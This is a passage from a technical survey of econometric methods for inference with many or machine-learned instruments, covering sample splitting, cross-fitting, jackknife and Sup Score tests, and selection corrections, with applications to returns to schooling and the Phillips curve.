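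The derivation uses the condition E(e | z) = 0, which is stronger than zero correlation. Zero correlation is enough if the rule only picks one instrument from a list. But a flexible learner may also use squares and interactions of the instruments, and these could be correlated with e even when the instruments themselves are not. Chen, Chen and Lewis (2021) argue in *Mostly Harmless Machine Learning* that most researchers already accept the stronger condition, since they claim that their instruments are as good as randomly assigned, not merely uncorrelated with the error. Under either condition, splitting does not make an invalid instrument valid.

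### Mikusheva's two theorems

The argument above covers the test. For the estimate β̂, the quality of the first stage matters. Let fᵢ = E[xᵢ | zᵢ] be the best possible prediction of x from the instruments, and let μ² be the concentration parameter that a researcher would have if f were known. Suppose that the first-stage method has an average squared error E[(f̂ᵢ − fᵢ)²] of order rₙ/n. The number rₙ then measures how hard the first stage is to learn. Mikusheva's first theorem states that the split-sample estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to β as the sample grows, if

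μ² / √rₙ → ∞.

(The theorem also requires that part two remain a fixed share of the sample and that f̂ keep a minimum covariance with f.)

For a least-squares first stage with K instruments, rₙ = K. For Lasso, when s instruments capture nearly all the signal, rₙ is s times the logarithm of K or n, whichever is larger. With the 1,530 quarter-of-birth instruments and 329,509 men, √rₙ is about 39 for least squares and would be about 11 for Lasso if ten instruments captured nearly all the signal. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out constants, but it indicates how much a researcher gains from knowing that the first stage is sparse.

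The square root comes from the sum Σ(f̂ᵢ − fᵢ)eᵢ, the part of the error in β̂ due to estimating the first stage. Given part one and the instruments, its terms are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so the sum is noise with a standard deviation of order √rₙ. Without splitting, the same sum in two-stage least squares has mean Kσₑᵥ, by the K/n formula. Splitting thus replaces a bias proportional to K with noise proportional to √K.

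The second theorem concerns standard errors. Let êᵢ = yᵢ − β̂xᵢ, and compute the usual squared standard error for a single instrument,

se² = Σ f̂ᵢ²êᵢ² / (Σ f̂ᵢxᵢ)²,

on part two. If the constructed instrument is informative enough for β̂ to be consistent, (β̂ − β)/se converges to a standard normal distribution. Ordinary t-tests and intervals are then valid, as though f̂ had been the only instrument available from the start.

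The theorem holds even if the selection step is inconsistent. Lasso may pick a different set of instruments in every sample, however large the samples are, and f̂ may never approach f. An unlucky choice in part one gives a longer interval in part two, but the interval still has the right coverage given that choice. Mikusheva proves this by treating part one as fixed and letting only part two grow. The usual theory for Lasso without splitting instead assumes that a few instruments approximate f well, which a researcher cannot easily check.

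### Using every observation

Splitting leaves part of the sample out of the test. Cross-fitting brings it back by letting the two parts exchange roles. The rule learned on part one supplies the instrument for part two, the rule learned on part two supplies the instrument for part one, and the researcher pools the sums:

β̂ = (Σ₁ f̂⁽²⁾ᵢyᵢ + Σ₂ f̂⁽¹⁾ᵢyᵢ) / (Σ₁ f̂⁽²⁾ᵢxᵢ + Σ₂ f̂⁽¹⁾ᵢxᵢ).

The subscripts 1 and 2 show which part each sum covers, and the superscripts show which part produced the rule. Mikusheva's first theorem applies to this estimate too, but the second does not. The errors in part one enter the first sum directly and also helped shape the rule in the second sum, so we cannot hold both parts fixed at once. When μ²/rₙ → ∞, this dependence is negligible and cross-fitting is more precise than splitting. When μ² grows faster than √rₙ but not faster than rₙ, the distribution of the cross-fitted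 estimate is unknown, so Mikusheva does not recommend cross-fitting for wide use.

Chen and colleagues prove that the cross-fitted estimate is asymptotically normal under different conditions. The estimated instrument must converge to some limit as the sample grows, though not necessarily to f, and that limit must be a strong instrument. When the instrument may be weak, they run a separate Anderson-Rubin test on each half. The values that lie in both halves' 97.5% confidence sets form a 95% confidence set, which is valid however the halves depend on each other.

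With more folds, each rule can learn from more data. Twenty folds leave out only 5% of the sample at a time, and the jackknife leaves out one observation. In *Jackknife Instrumental Variables Estimation* (1995), Angrist, Imbens and Krueger predict each observation's x from a first stage that excludes that observation. For a least-squares first stage there is a shortcut that avoids running n regressions. Two-stage least squares can be written as

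β̂ = Σ Pᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ / Σ Pᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ are the elements of the matrix Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′ and the sums run over all pairs of observations. Dropping the pairs with i = j, the diagonal terms behind the K/n bias, gives almost the same answer as the jackknife. The estimates of 9.9% and 7.2% for the return to schooling, quoted earlier, are deleted-diagonal estimates.

Such estimates are consistent and asymptotically normal when the concentration parameter grows faster than √K, but Mikusheva and Sun warn that the usual standard errors understate their uncertainty. There are corrected formulas for the standard errors, and a version of the first-stage F-statistic for many instruments. When this statistic exceeds 4.14, a t-test with a nominal size of 5% should have an actual size below 10%. In the schooling data it is 13.4 with 180 instruments and 6.2 with 1,530, so the intervals are reliable even though the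 ordinary F-statistics are low. A deleted-diagonal version of the Anderson-Rubin test also remains valid when K is a sizeable fraction of n.

### Deleting the diagonal after a search

In the earlier example with 200 candidates, deleting the diagonal left most of the overfitting from a full-sample search in place. The same happens after Lasso. The weights Pᵢⱼ depend only on the instruments if these are fixed in advance, but they also depend on v if Lasso chose the instruments using the full sample. The weighted products of different observations' errors then no longer average zero.

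A researcher could instead repeat the whole search n times, leaving out a different observation each time. Each f̂ᵢ is then exogenous for its own observation, but this is not enough to make a test valid. In a large sample, leaving out one observation rarely changes which of the 200 irrelevant candidates fits best, so nearly every search selects the same one. The Anderson-Rubin statistic is then the same as after one search of the full sample, and with ρ = 0.5 a 10% test still rejects the true β about 43% of the time. The errors average zero only because, in rare samples where two candidates almost tie, large errors in the opposite direction offset the rest.

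Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover this example, because the chosen instrument neither converges nor becomes strong. Cross-fitting with many folds carries some of the same risk, because any two of its training samples overlap almost completely. A single split is safer when a search is likely to find weak instruments.

### Time series and clusters

Sample splitting assumes independent observations. Mikusheva identifies two obstacles in macroeconomic data: errors in neighbouring periods are correlated, and instruments are exogenous in only one direction. Last year's interest rate may be unrelated to this quarter's inflation shock, but next year's interest rate will probably respond to it. A random split would mix the periods, so the rule learned on the first part could depend on shocks that also enter the test.

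The solution is to use an earlier block of time as part one and a later block as part two, with a gap between them. In the Phillips curve, the error in period t includes a forecast mistake that becomes known only in period t + 1, so a one-period gap is enough to make the estimated instrument exogenous in part two. Mikusheva's third theorem gives the same normal approximation as before, with standard errors that allow for correlation over time.

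The parts cannot swap roles, because a rule learned on later data may reflect the earlier shocks. Cross-fitting, the jackknife and the deleted diagonal therefore fail in their simplest forms. Mikusheva suggests a jackknife that predicts each period's x only from past data and skips the most recent periods, although the conditions for its validity are harder to verify. Splitting also leaves little data when the series is short. Dovì's 179 observations would leave fewer than 90 for choosing among 359 instruments. And if the economy changed, an instrument that predicted inflation well in the first half might not do so in the second.

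Clustered data, such as pupils within schools, need to be split by whole clusters, so that no school has pupils on both sides of a split. Meng (2026) does this in *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, which studies designs where the instruments are given and machine learning removes the influence of control variables. In two simulated designs, 95% Anderson-Rubin sets that accounted for the clusters covered the true value 94.8% and 95.1% of the time, compared with 51% and 69% for sets that ignored them.

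When a researcher compares several learning methods, Meng splits the data into three parts, one for training the methods, one for choosing the method that predicts best, and one for testing. Instruments that researchers must construct, such as a judge's leniency measured from past decisions, must also be built from data outside the test fold. Even with these safeguards, coverage fell to 91.2% in one simulation with clusters and a weak constructed instrument, compared with 95.6% when the simulated researcher could observe leniency directly.

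### Lost power and the choice of split

An even split doubles the variance of the test statistic's estimated correlation, so with an equally good instrument the confidence interval is about 41% longer. The search also has less to go on. Suppose that one of 200 candidates is relevant, with an expected first-stage t-statistic of 3 in the full sample, and the other 199 are irrelevant. Searching the full sample finds the relevant one about 51% of the time. In half the sample its expected t-statistic is 2.1, and the search finds it only about 21% of the time. A candidate with an expected t-statistic of 10 would win almost always in both cases. Against these losses, Mikusheva sets the freedom to use whichever learning method suits the application, which may produce a better instrument and so a more powerful test. (How the power of splitting compares with that of a Sup test is a matter for the next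 section.)

The results also depend on which observations happen to fall in each part. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, describe a common criticism of splitting in ordinary regression, that two people who analyse the same data may select different variables and so answer different questions. In one of their simulations, a variable with a large true effect was selected in only about 77% of random even splits. The problem is milder in IV regression with a single constant β, because every split tests the same hypotheses about β, although one split may produce a short interval and another an unbounded one.

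This variation creates a new selection problem. The guarantee holds for a split that the researcher fixed before looking at the results. A researcher who tries ten splits and reports the most striking result is selecting on the test data again. If the ten splits pick different irrelevant instruments, their tests are nearly independent, and the chance that at least one rejects the true β at the 10% level is close to 65%. Returning to part one for another instrument after a disappointing result in part two has the same effect. A reader cannot detect either practice from the published test.

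The simplest safeguard is to commit to one split in advance, for example by publishing the random seed. A researcher who wants to use several splits can divide the significance level by the number of splits, or report twice the median of their p-values. Doubling the median is valid even though the splits overlap. For twice the median to fall below 5%, at least half the p-values must be below 2.5%. Under a true null hypothesis, the expected share of such p-values is at most 2.5%, so the share can reach one half at most 5% of the time. Simultaneous methods avoid the problem by allowing for every selection the analyst could have made. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, point out that their confidence regions remain valid even if the analyst starts the selection over as often as desired.

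### Adding noise instead of splitting

Rasines and Young study a substitute for splitting that lets both steps use every observation. The idea of selecting on artificially perturbed data goes back to Tian and Taylor (2018). Let Y be the vector of outcomes, with normal errors of known variance σ². The researcher generates artificial noise W with mean zero and variance γσ², and forms

U = Y + W and V = Y − W/γ.

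The covariance of U and V is σ² − γσ²/γ = 0, and since both are normal, they are independent. The researcher can therefore use U to select variables in any way and then use V for inference, as if V were a fresh sample. A smaller γ leaves more information for selection and less for inference, and γ = 1 splits it evenly.

In ordinary regression with normal errors, Rasines and Young prove that the noise method gives shorter confidence intervals on average than random splits of the corresponding size. This is because the noise spreads the information evenly, while a split can leave an unbalanced set of observations for inference. The difference was largest in simulations with 200 observations and 30 variables where splitting left only 50 observations for inference, and the noise method's intervals were about 75% shorter there. The noise method also found more of the relevant variables, and its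 selections were more stable. About 77% of splits selected one variable that, in most datasets, more than 90% of noise draws selected.

Rasines and Young do not discuss instruments, but their construction fits the example with 200 candidates. The analyst draws an independent standard normal ωⱼ for each candidate, chooses the one with the largest absolute value of aⱼ + ωⱼ, and bases the test on bⱼ − ρωⱼ. These two quantities have covariance ρ − ρ = 0, so the test is independent of the search. The search has as much information as in an even split, but the test statistic has a variance of 1 + ρ². For ρ = 0.5, this makes the interval near the true β about 12% longer than one from the full sample, compared with 41% for an even split. The interval lengthens less when there is less endogeneity, because the search then reveals less about the errors in the test.

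The method requires good estimates of σ² in regression, and of ρ as well in the IV example, for each value of β₀. It also requires errors that are close to normal, or a sample large enough for a normal approximation to hold after selection. Splitting independent observations requires none of this, because the two parts are independent by construction. Redrawing the noise until the result looks good would bias the test, just as redrawing the split would. Data carving, a related refinement, uses the information left in the selection sample after selection.

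### The case for machine-learned instruments

Angrist and Frandsen's poor results with machine learning came mostly from first stages that learned and predicted on the same data. Chen and colleagues argue that with splitting, machine learning can make a real improvement when the instruments affect x in a nonlinear way. A linear first stage may then make a strong instrument look weak. They derive a simple guide to how much a better first stage is worth. For an instrument f̂ learned on separate data, n times the squared error of β̂ is, in large samples, distributed like

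(1/R²) × (variance of e / variance of x) × χ²₁,

where R² is the share of the variance of x that f̂ predicts out of sample and χ²₁ is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Doubling R² halves the typical squared error. A researcher can measure R² on held-out data and keep the method that predicts best, provided that the data for this comparison are separate from the data for the test.

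By this measure, it is unsurprising that machine learning did not help with quarter of birth. Those instruments are indicators equal to 0 or 1, so a linear regression already captures most of what they can predict. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments modelled on these data, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had an out-of-sample R² of 0.039%, compared with 0.05% for linear regression. The formula implies that squared errors are about 28% larger with boosting.

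If the researcher lets a learner use nonlinear functions of the control variables as well as the instruments, the learner can predict x from the controls alone, and the researcher may get a precise estimate from an instrument that has no effect on x. Chen and colleagues prevent this by letting the controls enter the prediction only linearly.

A more basic limitation is that, when the effect of x differs between people, the estimate is a weighted average of individual effects, with weights that depend on the instrument. Yu (2026), in *Identification and Inference with Machine-Learned Instruments*, shows that each person's effect is weighted in proportion to how strongly the learned instrument and x move together among people with that effect. Two learners, or one learner on two random splits, can therefore estimate different averages. Each interval is valid for its own average, but not necessarily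 for the average that a perfect first stage would give. Yu proposes a correction that also predicts y from the instruments and controls, which keeps the estimand the same whatever the learner.

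## Sup tests that use every candidate

Splitting the sample in half leaves less data for the test, and the result depends on which observations fall into which half. Sup tests avoid both problems because the researcher never chooses an instrument. The researcher computes a statistic for every candidate on the full sample, takes the largest (the "Sup", short for supremum), and compares it with a critical value high enough to account for the search across candidates.

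### The Sup Score test

Belloni, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Sparse Models and Methods for Optimal Instruments*, introduced the Sup Score test for IV models. Their main method selects instruments with Lasso, but Lasso may select none when instruments are weak, so they needed a fallback. To test β = β₀ with K instruments at level α:

1. Compute the implied error eᵢ(β₀) = yᵢ − β₀xᵢ for every observation.
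2. For each instrument j, compute Sⱼ(β₀) = Σᵢ zᵢⱼeᵢ(β₀) / √(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²eᵢ(β₀)²).
3. Take the largest absolute value, maxⱼ |Sⱼ(β₀)|.
4. Reject β₀ if this exceeds c·Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2K), where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution and c is a constant slightly above 1.
5. Repeat for a grid of values of β₀, and report those that the test does not reject.

If there are control variables, the researcher first removes their influence from y, x and every instrument. The division in step 2, called studentising, puts all the instruments on the same scale. Each Sⱼ is then approximately standard normal at the true β, even if the error variance depends on the instruments.

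The critical value comes from the Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the K statistics a false-alarm rate of α/K so that the total rate cannot exceed α. With 200 candidates, α = 10% and c = 1, the critical value is 3.48. The exact value for 200 independent candidates is 3.47, compared with 1.645 for one instrument fixed in advance. The exact value rises to 4.04 for 2,000 independent candidates and 5.44 for two million. Because the critical value grows slowly, roughly like √(2 log K), the test can handle far more instruments than observations. The validity theorem of Belloni and colleagues requires log K to grow more slowly than the cube root of the sample size, along with some conditions on the errors and controls.

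The constant c matters more than it seems to. According to Ding, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Inference of high-dimensional weak instrumental variable regression models without ridge-regularization*, the test uses c = 1.1. This raises the critical value for 200 candidates from 3.48 to 3.83, which cuts the size of a nominal 10% test to about 2.5% if the candidates are independent. Ding and colleagues attribute the test's conservatism to the Bonferroni correction. They replace it with a critical value based on the limiting distribution of the maximum, and reject when

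maxⱼ Sⱼ² ≥ 2 log K − log log K − log π − 2 log log(1/(1 − α)),

where π is the number 3.14159…, not the first-stage coefficients. For K = 200 and α = 10% this gives a critical value of 3.51 for the maximum, slightly above the plain Bonferroni value. In this example, the whole improvement comes from dropping the factor of 1.1.

Belloni and colleagues also note that, with a suitable penalty, the confidence set contains exactly those values β₀ for which a Lasso regression of the implied error on all the instruments sets every coefficient to zero.

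### Why the first stage does not matter

As in the Anderson-Rubin test, neither x nor π enters the statistic at the true β, so the distribution of the maximum depends only on the instruments and e. The test has the right size whether the relevant instruments are strong or weak, few or many, and whether or not their effect on x is linear. It still requires every candidate to be valid.

Choosing an instrument by its fit means searching through the candidates' correlations with x, whereas the Sup test searches directly through their correlations with the implied error. This is the worst possible search, because no rule for choosing one instrument can produce a statistic larger than the maximum. The critical value of 3.47 already allows for this search, whatever ρ is.

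If all 200 candidates are irrelevant, the confidence set will usually be very wide or unbounded, as with a split. If one instrument is strong, Belloni and colleagues show that the set eventually excludes values further from β than about √(log K / n), or √(log n / n) if n is larger than K. Knowing the right instrument from the start would reduce this distance to about 1/√n, so searching increases it by a logarithmic factor.

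### Critical values from a bootstrap

The Bonferroni correction ignores correlation between instruments. If the 200 candidates are really 20 independent variables, each recorded ten times, the correct 10% critical value is 2.79, but Bonferroni gives 3.48.

A multiplier bootstrap adjusts for this. The researcher draws an independent standard normal number gᵢ for each observation and recomputes the maximum with gᵢeᵢ(β₀) in place of eᵢ(β₀). The multipliers break any link between the instruments and the error but preserve the correlations among the instruments. After 1,000 repetitions, the 90th percentile of the recomputed maxima is the critical value for a 10% test.

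*An Identification- and Dimensionality-Robust Test for Instrumental Variables Models* (Navjeevan, 2023) simulates a Sup Score test with bootstrap critical values and a nominal size of 5%. The actual size was between 3.2% and 4.5% with 15 instruments, and between 0.4% and 1.8% with 150. In the 150-instrument case, it was closer to nominal with 500 observations than with 200. The bootstrap therefore does not remove all of the test's conservatism in samples of this size.

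### A version for time series

The Sup Score test of Belloni and colleagues treats the instruments as fixed and the errors as independent, which rules out most macroeconomic data. Dovì adapted it to series that depend on their own past. The statistic is

R(β₀) = maxⱼ |Σₜ zₜⱼeₜ(β₀)| / √T,

where T is the number of periods. Dovì does not divide by estimated standard deviations, but scales each instrument beforehand so that its units of measurement do not affect the result.

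If the products zₜⱼeₜ are correlated from one period to the next, using a separate multiplier for each period would destroy that correlation, and the critical value could be too low. Dovì therefore cuts the sample into blocks of consecutive periods, adds up the products within each block, and subtracts the mean of these sums. Each bootstrap draw multiplies every block sum by one standard normal number, adds up the results for each instrument, and takes the largest absolute total divided by √T. Using one multiplier per block preserves the correlation within blocks. Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation but leave fewer blocks to resample, and 179 quarters give only 44 blocks of four.

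Dovì proves that the size does not exceed α in large samples under three main conditions:

- The products zₜⱼeₜ are stationary, with mean zero and finite fourth moments.
- The products have short memory. If fresh draws replaced all the shocks up to period 0, the effect on the product in period t would have to shrink geometrically as t grows. Standard vector autoregressions satisfy this under suitable assumptions.
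- The number of instruments grows no faster than exp(T^b), with b below 1/15, and the block length grows at a suitable rate.

The last condition still allows exponential growth, but it is much stricter than the cube-root condition for independent data. It also gives little guidance for a particular sample. For T = 179 and b = 1/15, exp(T^b) is only about 4, but the theorem allows any constant multiple of this.

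The simulations are more informative. In the 27 artificial economies described earlier, the Sup Score test rejected the true values between 1.6% and 4.1% of the time at a nominal size of 10%, far less often than thresholding or Lasso. In the one economy where Dovì tested false values, it rejected some of them. Dovì describes the test's power as low when explaining the width of the confidence sets in the application.

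### The Phillips curve with 359 instruments

Dovì built the 359 instruments for the US Phillips curve from 90 economic series, with four past values of each. The series come from a standard list compiled by McCracken and Ng, so probably nobody chose them for their correlation with inflation in this equation.

The 90% Sup Score sets are considerably wider than those from the traditional instruments and from the overlapping set that crude thresholding picked. They are also wider than the set based on Lasso, but narrower than the one from randomly selected instruments. (According to the paper's conclusion, they are wider than all the others, which contradicts its results section.) The Sup Score sets hardly change across block lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 quarters. They exclude some combinations of λ and γ_f, but they include λ = 0 (cost pressure has no effect on inflation) for some values of γ_f,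 and γ_f = 0 (expected inflation has no effect on inflation) for some values of λ.

Dovì says the widths differ because the other methods reject true values too often and because the Sup Score test has low power. The application does not show how much each contributes. If the test's actual size is about 3%, as in the simulations, a nominal 90% set is closer to a 97% set and would be too wide even without selection bias in the older results.

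### Power compared with a half-sample split

Whether a Sup test or a split is more powerful depends on how easily the search can find the right instrument. Suppose that one of the 200 independent candidates is now relevant and that, for some false β₀, its statistic has mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in the full sample. A researcher who had chosen this instrument in advance would reject β₀ with a 10% test about 99% of the time.

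In the Sup test, the relevant instrument's test statistic exceeds the critical value of 3.47 with probability 70%. At least one of the 199 other instruments exceeds it by chance about 10% of the time, which brings the total power to 73%. The strength of the first stage has no further effect, because the test does not use it.

In an even split, the relevant statistic has a mean of 4/√2 = 2.83 in the test half. The critical value is 1.645, so the test rejects 88% of the time if the search has found the right instrument and 10% of the time if it has not. If the relevant instrument has an expected first-stage t-statistic of 6 in the full sample, the search finds that instrument about 88% of the time, and overall power is 79%. With the expected t-statistic of 3 used earlier, the search finds the instrument only 21% of the time, and power falls to 27%.

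The table adds a false value closer to β, where the mean is 3, and one where the mean is 5.

| Mean of the relevant statistic | Sup test | Split, first-stage t = 6 | Split, first-stage t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 87% | 29% |

With a mean of 4, the two methods perform equally well at a first-stage t-statistic of about 5.5. The split is better when one instrument clearly stands out and β₀ is not too far from β. However, its power is limited because in some samples the researcher has chosen an irrelevant instrument, which makes every value of β₀ hard to reject. Its maximum power is about 90% with t = 6 and 29% with t = 3.

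In the weak case, the mean of the statistic cannot exceed t/√(1 − ρ²). With t = 3, a mean of 4 therefore requires |ρ| ≥ 0.66, and a mean of 5 requires |ρ| ≥ 0.8. With ρ = 0.5, the highest possible mean is about 3.5, where the Sup test is still more powerful than the split, at roughly 55% against 25%.

These figures use the exact critical value. With the factor of 1.1, the Sup test's power at a mean of 4 drops from 73% to 58%, well below that of the split-sample test with a strong first stage. Belloni and colleagues found similar results in simulations with 100 correlated instruments. Their Sup test was substantially undersized, and it had much less power than the Lasso-based methods when identification was strong. They recommend it only for samples where Lasso selects no instruments.

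### Largest correlation or sum of correlations

The Sup test uses only the largest statistic, so it detects many small signals poorly. If each of the 200 instruments has a statistic with mean 0.5, the data contain plenty of evidence against β₀, but hardly any single statistic will reach 3.47. The Sup test then has a power of about 27%, compared with about 84% for a test that adds up the 200 squared statistics. If one instrument's statistic has mean 4 and the other instruments are irrelevant, the Sup test has the higher power, at 73% compared with 31% for the test based on the sum.

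The usual test based on a sum is the jackknifed Anderson-Rubin test. The ordinary Anderson-Rubin statistic is, apart from scaling, ΣᵢΣₗ Pᵢₗeᵢ(β₀)eₗ(β₀), with Pᵢₗ the elements of Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′ as before. Even at the true β its terms with i = l have a positive mean, which grows with K. Mikusheva and Sun drop these terms and use

AR(β₀) = Σᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ Pᵢₗeᵢ(β₀)eₗ(β₀) / √(KΦ̂),

where KΦ̂ estimates the variance of the sum. At the true β this is approximately standard normal when K is large, and the test rejects for large positive values only. At a false value β₀ its mean shifts upwards by

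(β − β₀)²μ² / √(KΦ),

where μ² measures the total information in the instruments and Φ is the quantity that Φ̂ estimates. It makes no difference to the shift whether μ² comes from one instrument or from all of them. Adding irrelevant instruments raises K and so reduces the shift. A sum over 200 independent instruments has noise with a standard deviation of √(2 × 200) = 20, so a single instrument with mean 4, which contributes 16, is hard to notice. With 2,000 instruments the standard deviation is 63. The same increase raises the Sup test's critical value only from 3.47 to 4.04.

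The choice of the variance estimate Φ̂ affects power. Squaring the implied errors gives a simple estimate that is correct at the true β. At a distant β₀, however, the instruments predict a large part of the implied errors, so squaring the errors overstates the variance and makes β₀ harder to reject. Mikusheva and Sun instead multiply each implied error by its residual from a regression on the instruments, then correct for the correlation between residuals. This increases power most when a few instruments contain most of the information.

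In the schooling data, the 95% jackknifed Anderson-Rubin sets for the return to a year of school run from 0.8% to 20% with 180 instruments and from −4.7% to 20% with 1,530. The intervals based on the deleted-diagonal estimate are much narrower and also reliable here.

The jackknifed test needs fewer instruments than observations, and it can reject a true null too often. In Navjeevan's simulations its size was above the nominal 5% in 23 of 24 designs and reached 11.2%. In *A Ridge-Regularised Jackknifed Anderson-Rubin Test*, Dovì, Kock and Mavroeidis (2022) remove the limit on the number of instruments by adding a positive constant to the diagonal of Z′Z before inverting it. In their simulations this test had about as much power as the Sup Score test when few instruments were informative, which is more favourable to the sum than the calculation above, where only one instrument is relevant.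 It had substantially more power when many were informative. Ding and colleagues use products of the instruments instead of the inverse, which also works when there are more instruments than observations.

Both extensions assume independent observations, and Dovì and colleagues say that their proof is difficult to adapt to errors that are correlated over time. Neither extension can therefore directly replace Dovì's Sup test for the Phillips curve. *Robust Inference with High-Dimensional Instruments* (Feng, Jaidee and Wang, 2025) proposes another test that allows more instruments than observations and lets errors be correlated across a network or across space.

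A researcher who does not know whether the signal is concentrated or spread out can combine the maximum and sum tests. Ding and colleagues prove that the two statistics are independent in large samples under the null hypothesis. They add −2 log p for the two p-values and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 0.05 and 0.40 give a total of 7.82, just above the 10% critical value of 7.78. The researcher has to commit to the combined test, because running the two tests separately and reporting the smaller p-value would again select on the data.

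### Using the first stage without splitting

Sup tests are robust because they don't use the relation between x and the instruments, but this also reduces their power when that relation is strong. Navjeevan proposes using this relation without splitting the sample, by removing from x the part that is correlated with the implied error and building the first stage from what remains.

The example with 200 candidates shows why this works. At the true β, the first-stage statistic aⱼ and the test statistic bⱼ have correlation ρ, so aⱼ − ρbⱼ is uncorrelated with bⱼ and, since both are normal, independent of it. A researcher can therefore pick the candidate with the largest absolute value of aⱼ − ρbⱼ and test it on the full sample against 1.645. Navjeevan's test instead combines the instruments with a ridge regression that leaves out each observation in turn. It also requires a consistent estimate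 of the correlation that replaces ρ. In the simulations, its size was between 4.2% and 5.5% at a nominal 5%.

The subtraction causes problems at some false values. In the example, it removes the entire first-stage signal at β₀ = β + 1/ρ, so the researcher picks instruments at random. The relevant instrument's correlation with the implied error is also strongest at this value, so the Sup test is most powerful there. Navjeevan therefore switches to the Sup Score test when the adjusted first stage appears to contain no signal. The combined test had good power throughout, although the tests based on sums sometimes did better at distant false values.

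*A Conditional Linear Combination Test with Many Weak Instruments* (2022) combines the jackknifed Anderson-Rubin test, which is based on a sum, with a test that uses the first stage. The combined test is more efficient than the Anderson-Rubin test alone when identification is strong.

### When the confidence set is empty

A Sup test rejects β₀ when even one instrument appears correlated with the implied error. A single invalid instrument among hundreds of candidates can therefore make the test reject the true β. If the test rejects every value on the grid, the confidence set is empty.

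In Navjeevan's applications, the 95% Sup Score set was empty for 13 of 18 combinations of outcome and instrument set in the film data mentioned earlier. It was also empty in the schooling data, with both 180 and 1,530 instruments. If the model is correctly specified and the instruments are valid, a 95% set should contain the true β at least 95% of the time, so it should be empty at most 5% of the time. Navjeevan reads the empty sets as a possible sign that the linear model is wrong. Effects that vary from person to person could also cause them, as with the Anderson-Rubin test.

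In the schooling data, Navjeevan's own test gave very short, non-empty intervals of 6.7% to 10.1% with 180 instruments and 0.8% to 4.2% with 1,530. These intervals do not overlap, so they cannot both contain the true return. A researcher who split the sample would get no warning, because an Anderson-Rubin set based on one constructed instrument is never empty. An empty Sup Score set is inconvenient, but it can reveal a problem that a researcher would miss by looking only at more precise-looking intervals.

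### Naming individual instruments

The instrument that attains the maximum may not be the relevant one. Dovì recorded which instrument attained it at each of 48,520 combinations of λ and γ_f, and only nine of the 359 ever did. Past values of labour's share of income accounted for 41% of the combinations, last quarter's hourly earnings in manufacturing for 29%, and housing starts in the north-eastern United States three quarters earlier for 23%. Unlike the labour share, housing starts were not among the traditional instruments or those that thresholding and Lasso selected. Dovì takes this as a sign that relevant instruments may be ones that intuition would miss.

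These counts describe the sample and are not tests. Some instrument must have the largest statistic at each combination, even if all 359 are irrelevant. Neighbouring combinations imply nearly the same errors, so an instrument that correlates with those errors by chance can have the largest statistic at thousands of combinations. In the example with 200 candidates and a mean of 4, an irrelevant instrument has the largest statistic in about 17% of samples.

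To identify which instruments are correlated with the implied error at β₀, with a known error rate, the researcher has to test a separate null hypothesis of no correlation for each instrument. Researchers usually want to control the familywise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. The Sup critical value already controls this rate. If the researcher names every instrument whose own statistic exceeds 3.47, the chance of naming even one wrongly is at most 10%.

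Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed stepdown methods in 2005 that can name more instruments at the same error rate:

1. Compute the critical value for the maximum over all K candidates, and name every instrument that exceeds it.
2. Remove the named instruments and compute a new critical value for the maximum over the rest.
3. Name any remaining instrument that exceeds the new value, and repeat until no more do.

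The lower thresholds still keep the probability of any false rejection to at most 10%. Until the first false rejection, every instrument that truly has no correlation with the implied error remains in the pool, so the pool's critical value is at least as high as the one for those instruments alone. Their largest test statistic exceeds that second value with probability of at most 10%. A bootstrap at each step accounts for the correlation between instruments.

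The gain is small when few instruments qualify. With 200 independent candidates, naming 50 in the first round lowers the critical value only from 3.47 to 3.39. Naming 180 would lower it to 2.79.

In IV regression, a correctly named instrument may be relevant, in which case its correlation with the implied error shows that β₀ is false, or it may be invalid. An instrument that the procedure does not name may still be relevant but have too weak a signal to pass the threshold. If the researcher uses the named instruments in an ordinary Anderson-Rubin test on the same data, the post-selection bias returns.

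## Other corrections for selection

There are three ways to try to keep the instruments that a search found and still test on the full sample. A researcher can select so strictly that mistakes do little harm, calculate probabilities given the selection, or widen the intervals enough to cover every possible selection.

### Lasso with a strict penalty

Belloni and colleagues' main method, with the Sup Score test as a fallback, uses Lasso to choose instruments on the full sample and then runs an ordinary IV regression. It relies on approximate sparsity, meaning that a small set of instruments predicts x almost as well as all of them together. The researcher does not need to know which ones. Under this condition the estimate is asymptotically normal, even with far more instruments than observations. Earlier theory also required every relevant coefficient to be large enough for Lasso to find,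 but this result holds even if Lasso misses instruments with small effects.

Lasso's penalty protects against chance correlations. When the instruments are uncorrelated, Lasso keeps those whose first-stage t-statistics exceed a threshold. Suppose this threshold is 3.48, the Bonferroni value for 200 candidates, and all 200 are irrelevant. In about 90% of samples Lasso selects nothing, so the researcher has nothing to test. In the rest it selects an irrelevant instrument, and with ρ = 0.5 a 10% Anderson-Rubin test then rejects the true β about 60% of the time. The false rejection rate is about 6% over all samples, but about 60% for readers who see only the studies that found an instrument.

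The method also works poorly when the signal is dense. Suppose that each of the 200 instruments has an expected t-statistic of 1. Together they are highly informative, with a concentration parameter of 200, or 14 times √K. But each has only a 0.7% chance of passing the threshold, and in about 27% of samples none passes. An instrument that passes has an average t-statistic of about 3.8, of which 2.8 is due to chance. When only one instrument passes, the 10% test rejects the true β about 39% of the time. The deleted-diagonal methods described earlier suit this case much better because they don't require sparsity. Belloni and colleagues warn that Lasso may select too few or too many instruments when the first stage is weak or not sparse.

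They applied the method to court rulings on eminent domain, the government's power to take private property. Courts assign these cases to panels of three judges at random, so any combination of the judges' demographic characteristics can serve as an instrument. The instruments Lasso chose gave much larger first-stage statistics than those in an earlier study, and generally smaller standard errors. Any search for fit raises first-stage statistics, so this result is reassuring only if the penalty was strict enough.

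### Orthogonal moment conditions

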